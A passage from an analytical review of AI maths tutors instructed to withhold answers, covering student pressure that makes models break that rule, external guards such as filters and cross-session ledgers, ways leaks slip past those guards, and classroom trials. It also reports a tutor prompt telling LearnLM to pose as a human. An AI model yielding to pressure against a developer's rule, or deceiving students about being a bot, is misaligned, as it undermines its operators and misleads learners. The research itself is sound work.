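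The larger models seem to detect and refuse a plain order to break the rule, but they answer when the student makes answering look like good tutoring. This fits a mixed explanation, in which a general tendency to help makes the models more likely to answer and the student's argument makes the ban seem not to apply.

The gains from reasoning somewhat favour the instruction-following explanation. Adding a reasoning step cut the share of conversations in which Qwen2.5-32B leaked answers from 70% to 3%, without changing the model's parameters or any preference for complete answers that training put there. Writing a plan lets the model compare the student's message with the rule. It also restates the tutor's task immediately before the reply, so the most recent guidance in the context no longer comes from the student. In both cases, the improvement comes from changing which text governs the reply.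 A habit could still be involved, but it would have to be a shallow one that operates mainly when the model replies without planning.

The gains from stronger models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B did not beat the 32-billion-parameter version, and Claude Opus did not beat Haiku, which suggests that general ability isn't what mattered. GPT-5's lead may come more from OpenAI training its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. That would also support the instruction-following explanation, but outsiders can't check it.

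A better experiment would give the tutor a rule unrelated to answers, such as writing only in French, and then apply the same pressure. If the tutor broke that rule as readily as the rule against giving answers, we wouldn't need a special tendency to give answers to explain the result. None of these researchers ran that test, but Mussabayev and colleagues have a rough equivalent, a rule that prohibits the tutor from following the student off the subject. With the brief prompt, GPT-5 kept to that rule 77% of the time and to the rule against solving the problem 49% of the time. For Claude the figures were 76% and 59%, but Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with 53% and 79%. This is weak evidence that two of the three models may have a special tendency to give answers, since the judge was only 77% accurate on the rule against solving.

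### Guards outside the model

Developers can protect a tutor without settling this question by taking the decision away from the model that talks to the student. The separate step in *SHAPE* raised Claude Opus from 24% to 92%. Pisan (2026) went further in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, with a tutor for university programming courses. An ordinary program sets the maximum level of help from the student's record and never reads the student's messages. A filter removes solution code from the replies, and a second model checks the risky ones. These guards mainly restrict what the tutor can say, whereas Khanmigo's mathematics checker gave the tutor more of the solution.

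In Pisan's tests with scripted students, the share of replies that stayed within the limit under pressure rose from about 77% to 100%. The failures became subtler as he fixed them. At first the tutor gave fragments of code, and later it wrote no code but named the exact bug. The final score is less impressive than it sounds because each run had only about two dozen turns and Pisan adjusted the system using the same scripted students he tested it with.

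Kadir revised a rule-based checker until it was perfect on 200 test cases, but it then caught none of the leaks in a fresh set that used different encodings. His complete guard, which added a model-based check, cut the flagged leaks on new problems from 42 to 8, but it also lowered helpfulness by 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 2. In an earlier test, a stricter version eliminated every leak that the majority of judges had flagged, but it did so by replacing 581 of the tutor's 599 replies with stock ones.

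### Answers in instalments

Most guards reset with each conversation, so a student can collect a solution over several sessions that each look compliant. In November 2026, Muttineni, Narayan and David studied this in *Leaks by Installments*, using two small tutor models and 60 four-step arithmetic problems. In some tests, the student collected one step per session. In others, the tutor worked through a practice problem with the same structure but different numbers.

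Their defence is a ledger for each student that carries over between sessions. It breaks each problem's solution into steps and records which results and methods the tutor has already shown. Before each reply is sent, a program determines which steps the student could now complete. It blocks the reply if those steps include the final answer or make up more than half of the steps the student has not yet done alone. The table shows how often the student got the answer. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-3B and the second is for Phi-3.5-mini.

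| How the solution came out | No guard | Each reply checked | Each session checked | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per session | 43%, 100% | 9%, 21% | 6%, 7% | 6%, 7% |
| Worked practice problem | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 8%, 18% |

Adding the ledger to a check on each session gave no further benefit when the steps came out one at a time. It helped in a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions, where it reduced leaks from 34% to 25%. With practice problems, every other guard was useless, because the tutor never mentioned a number from the assigned problem. Scripted honest students still completed 98% of the problems with the ledger in place. These results come from tutors with 3 to 4 billion parameters and problems built from six templates, so they are only a first indication of how well the method works.

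Whether a worked practice problem counts as a leak is also debatable. Khanmigo Lite's prompt and Kadir's guard both let the tutor work through a different problem, and Macina and colleagues reward their tutor when a student can carry a method from one problem to a variant. A student who sees how to solve a problem about a garden of 60 square metres and then solves the one about a garden of 40 may have learned something about quadratics, or may only have copied the steps with new numbers. Tests with Muttineni and colleagues' scripted student can't show which, because it never makes an error in applying a method it has seen.

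## Trials with students of tutors told to withhold answers

Researchers have tried tutors told to withhold answers on students in Turkey, the United States and Britain. Unlike a simulated student, who keeps talking until the program ends the conversation, a real student can skip to the next exercise, copy from a friend or close the window, so a tutor that withholds every answer may lose its students. The researchers measured learning more carefully than how often the tutors gave answers away, so the evidence that the tutors followed their instructions is mostly indirect.

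### GPT-4 with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial of two versions of GPT-4 with high-school maths students in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor was prompted to guide students with hints instead of giving them the answer. For each problem, the prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes and how to respond to them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, nearly 1,000 students took part, and a third group practised with only traditional materials such as textbooks.

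All three groups then took an exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the results relative to the group that used traditional materials and never had AI. In practice sessions, students scored 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

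According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students in the GPT Base group copied answers, including wrong ones, onto their practice sheets without fully understanding them, while students in the GPT Tutor group attempted the problems and asked for help. This suggests that GPT Tutor mostly withheld answers and that students kept working when it did. But they were practising as part of their maths classes, where it is harder to stop working.

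The trial of GPT Tutor and GPT Base is the only one here that compares a tutor that withholds answers with one that gives them, but it does not isolate the effect of withholding. GPT Tutor had the correct solution in its prompt, but GPT Base had to work it out, so some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from students copying its errors.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, give students who are behind in maths an extra daily session of 25 to 40 minutes. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of 18 schools to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo set to coach students and withhold answers. The other grades carried on as before, often with practice software that had no chatbot. The trial ran from 2024 to 2026.

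In the second year, the researchers matched 563 students' messages to the exercises the students were working on. Almost all the students (96%) tried the tutor at least once. But the median student wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. These figures count a click on a suggested prompt as a message.

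| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that the short replies could reflect either minimal effort or normal cooperation with a tutor that asks questions. A student who types "5 and −8" when the tutor asks for the roots of the garden equation has done what the tutor asked, and may have thought hard about it.

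The researchers did not count how often Khanmigo gave away an answer. In the exchanges they paraphrase, it responded to a request for the answer by asking about a rectangle's rows and columns. Khan Academy's own tests in the same school year suggest, as a rough estimate, that the tutor gave away the final answer in about 6% of conversations before the company's changes and in fewer afterwards. Most students who asked for an answer therefore probably didn't get one.

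Over a school year, the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations compared with the usual remedial sessions, enough to move an average student up two or three percentile points. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found similar gains per hour of practice, so practice without Khanmigo could explain the improvement. Students who mastered more skills improved more, but among students who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This last comparison is only a correlation, because students chose how much to chat.

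In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan puts more weight on a larger figure, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. This is a reasonable estimate of how much the whole programme helped students who stayed in it, but it is not evidence that the tutor itself helped, because it combines the effects of Khanmigo and the practice exercises.

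### Why students used Khanmigo so little

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, published by the education news site the Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) writes that many students tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. Refusals may not have been the only reason. In a feature carried by WSB-TV, a geometry teacher at an Indiana high school found that students didn't much like Khanmigo, which sometimes made mistakes.

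The Tennessee figures only partly support Barshay's explanation. An unknown portion of the 12.6% of messages that showed little effort were requests for the answer. Students who wanted only the answer may have left after one or two tries, so a small share of the messages could still come from a large share of the students. But among students still in the remedial programme, conversations held steady at about 2.6 a week from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, while weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes. Some students could have given up without lowering the average if others began to chat more, and Oreopoulos and Low did not report what individual students did after a refusal.

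Khan Academy's randomised tests give further reason for doubt. When the tutor gave away fewer answers, conversations got longer, apparently because students kept asking. But Khan Academy randomised conversations rather than students, so the tests can't show whether the change affected how many students came back the next day.

A second explanation is that Khanmigo was too easy to ignore. Khan told Barshay that the old version sat in a separate tab that students had to click on. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he adds that students had to recognise when they needed help and know how to ask for it. He says that Khanmigo worked as intended for students who engaged with it, but that it changed learning less than many had hoped.

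The extra click needed to open the tutor probably did not matter much. Oreopoulos and Low describe a chat icon on the exercise page and a prominent "Tutor Me" button beside the one for the next question. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself shortly after the page loaded. The share of exercise sessions in which students sent a message did not detectably change, either overall or among sessions with a mistake. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have masked an increase, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

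Even with an open chat window, the student still has to start the conversation. Khan Academy's later redesign, which reached schools after the trial ended, removes that step. According to Barshay, Khanmigo now appears automatically after a wrong answer and offers to work through the problem with the student. If a student asks for help before trying, it gives little more than a hint and some encouragement.

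Khan also plans to give students credit for correcting a mistake with Khanmigo's help. This could address the complaint of one student in the Tennessee transcripts, who demanded the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it. That student may have wanted to learn how to solve the problem, but the exercise gave them no reason to. Neither the redesign nor the credit plan depends on giving students more answers, so Khan evidently believes that the refusals were not the main obstacle.

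The third explanation is that most students avoid extra work, whatever help they are offered. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students did not use it that way. Low use was a problem for educational software long before chatbots. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such software as directed.

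Students also made little use of an AI reading tutor. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them*, describes two randomised trials with about 350 elementary school students. The schools set aside time for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, but the children used the tutor for only a few minutes. A reading tutor has few homework answers to withhold, so refusals to give answers probably weren't the reason for the low use. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that use was too low to find out whether the tutoring worked. Human tutors who encouraged the children raised use but not achievement.

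Better design may help somewhat. In the Arizona study that Barshay describes, 6,000 middle-school students had access to a maths tutor called Goblins, which let them talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher in English, Spanish and other languages. Teachers chose the problems. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually high for such software, though only 6% used it for half an hour or more. But counting solved problems doesn't measure how much students talked to the tutor. The Tennessee students also practised regularly, averaging about 30 minutes a week, mostly without talking to the tutor.

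Low motivation seems the best explanation, because it applies to the reading tutor and older software as well as Khanmigo. Refusals may have made things worse for students who came only for answers. To measure this effect, Khan Academy could let Khanmigo show a random half of students the solution after two serious attempts, and check whether they use it more than the other half. The Tennessee trial had no such group.

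### LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Eedi is a maths platform with multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. The researchers randomly assigned some students to get a pre-written hint after a mistake on the first question of a unit. For the others, the platform automatically started a chat, at random either with a human tutor or with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision.

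The two kinds of chat looked the same to students. LearnLM's prompt gave it a human name and told it not to let students know it was a bot, although students had heard before the trial that their tutors might use AI. The prompt also called for short Socratic messages, included an explanation of the correct answer, and ended with "Do not give the student the answer." LearnLM therefore had to withhold an answer that was already in its context.

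Seventeen experienced tutors read all 3,617 of LearnLM's drafts before students saw them and sent 74.4% without any change. They edited or rewrote the other 926, for these main reasons:

- In 44.3% of the edits, they adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on.
- In 33.6%, they made a message clearer or corrected its facts or context.
- In 19.5%, they changed its tone, for example by removing an emoji.

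The researchers did not report how often LearnLM gave away answers. But these three reasons account for 97% of the edits, so the tutors probably didn't often have to remove an answer. If anything, the tutors gave more help than LearnLM did. In one case, a student had chosen the correct option and LearnLM asked them to explain why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with the explanation.

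Edits to the pace affected about 11% of all drafts, and all five interviewed tutors raised the problem. Some students got frustrated and lost interest in the question. One tutor imitated a typical reply to another round of questions: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" This student already has the answer and wants to leave, which is different from wanting to be given it. LearnLM's prompt allowed it either to send such a student back to the lesson or to dig deeper, and it often dug deeper, so it could annoy students even while following the ban on giving answers.

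After a supervised chat with LearnLM, students answered the original question correctly on the second try 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%, respectively. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on this question is promising but uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

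The comparison with hints probably favours tutoring a little. Students could cancel a chat before it began, and the researchers counted those who did among the students who got hints. If less motivated students cancelled more often, this would lower the scores for hints. The comparison with human tutors doesn't have this problem, because students didn't know which kind of chat they were cancelling. However, supervisors removed LearnLM's most irritating questions, and more students might have lost patience without that supervision.

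The British trial removed several obstacles that students had faced in Tennessee. The chat started automatically after a mistake, and students seemed to be talking to a person, who could stop the questions when a student had had enough. Because these changes were made together, the trial can't show which mattered most. Oreopoulos and Low describe a smaller experiment in the Tennessee district that tested one of them by requiring some students to use an AI tutor after mistakes. The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

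### Study mode before an exam

OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with Google's AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam.

In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI, and each version of study mode also beat that group when OpenAI compared them separately. In neuroscience, students with study mode scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI says technical problems reduced some students' study time. It published these results in March 2026, while it was still analysing the data.

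OpenAI counted everyone it had offered study mode, whether or not they used it much. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of offering the tool, but it can't distinguish poor tutoring from low use. Students' use varied, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they asked for a direct answer or how often study mode gave one.

More importantly, no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics may have come from study mode's questions or simply from having a capable model to explain things. The Turkish trial gives some reason to expect ordinary ChatGPT to do worse, but its students were younger and used an older model that made many mistakes. OpenAI and its partners have since begun a study that will follow nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia for several months.

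### Would student feedback bring the answers back?

If students prefer tutors that give answers, training on their feedback could restore the direct-help default even after developers had trained it away. The trials give some support for this. Students in Turkey used GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot, mainly to get answers, and did not feel that they were learning less. PsyPost reports a large mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed, so a developer would not have detected the harm from their ratings. The ninth-graders in Singapore who explored more methods with StratL also rated it less helpful than the basic tutor, though there were only a few of them.

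Other students were more favourable to tutors that withheld answers. In the British trial, students who had chats rated the help 3.9 out of 5, while those who had hints rated it 3.6. Only 27 students responded and the chats included human tutors, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that students may accept a tutor that withholds the answer if it also ends the chat at the right moment. Training on ratings like these could teach a model to ask fewer unnecessary questions without teaching it to solve the problem for the student.

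Student behavior is also hard to interpret. A company that saw only Khanmigo's usage figures might conclude that students disliked its refusals and train it to give more answers. If the main cause was low motivation, this could increase use by students who want to copy but do little for the others. Rewarding the model when students return would bring back answer-giving only if answers made students return, which none of these trials measured.

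Student demand also doesn't explain well how the answer-giving default began. GPT Base already gave direct answers when the Turkish students first used it. Students may have contributed some of the earlier feedback on OpenAI's models, but much of it came from hired labelers, who weren't using the models for homework. Student demand more plausibly explains why the default persists. Khan Academy could respond to low use by redesigning Khanmigo while keeping its restrictions, partly because schools choose the product and want those restrictions. A general chatbot has to satisfy students directly, and a student who dislikes its questions can turn off study mode or switch to another chatbot.
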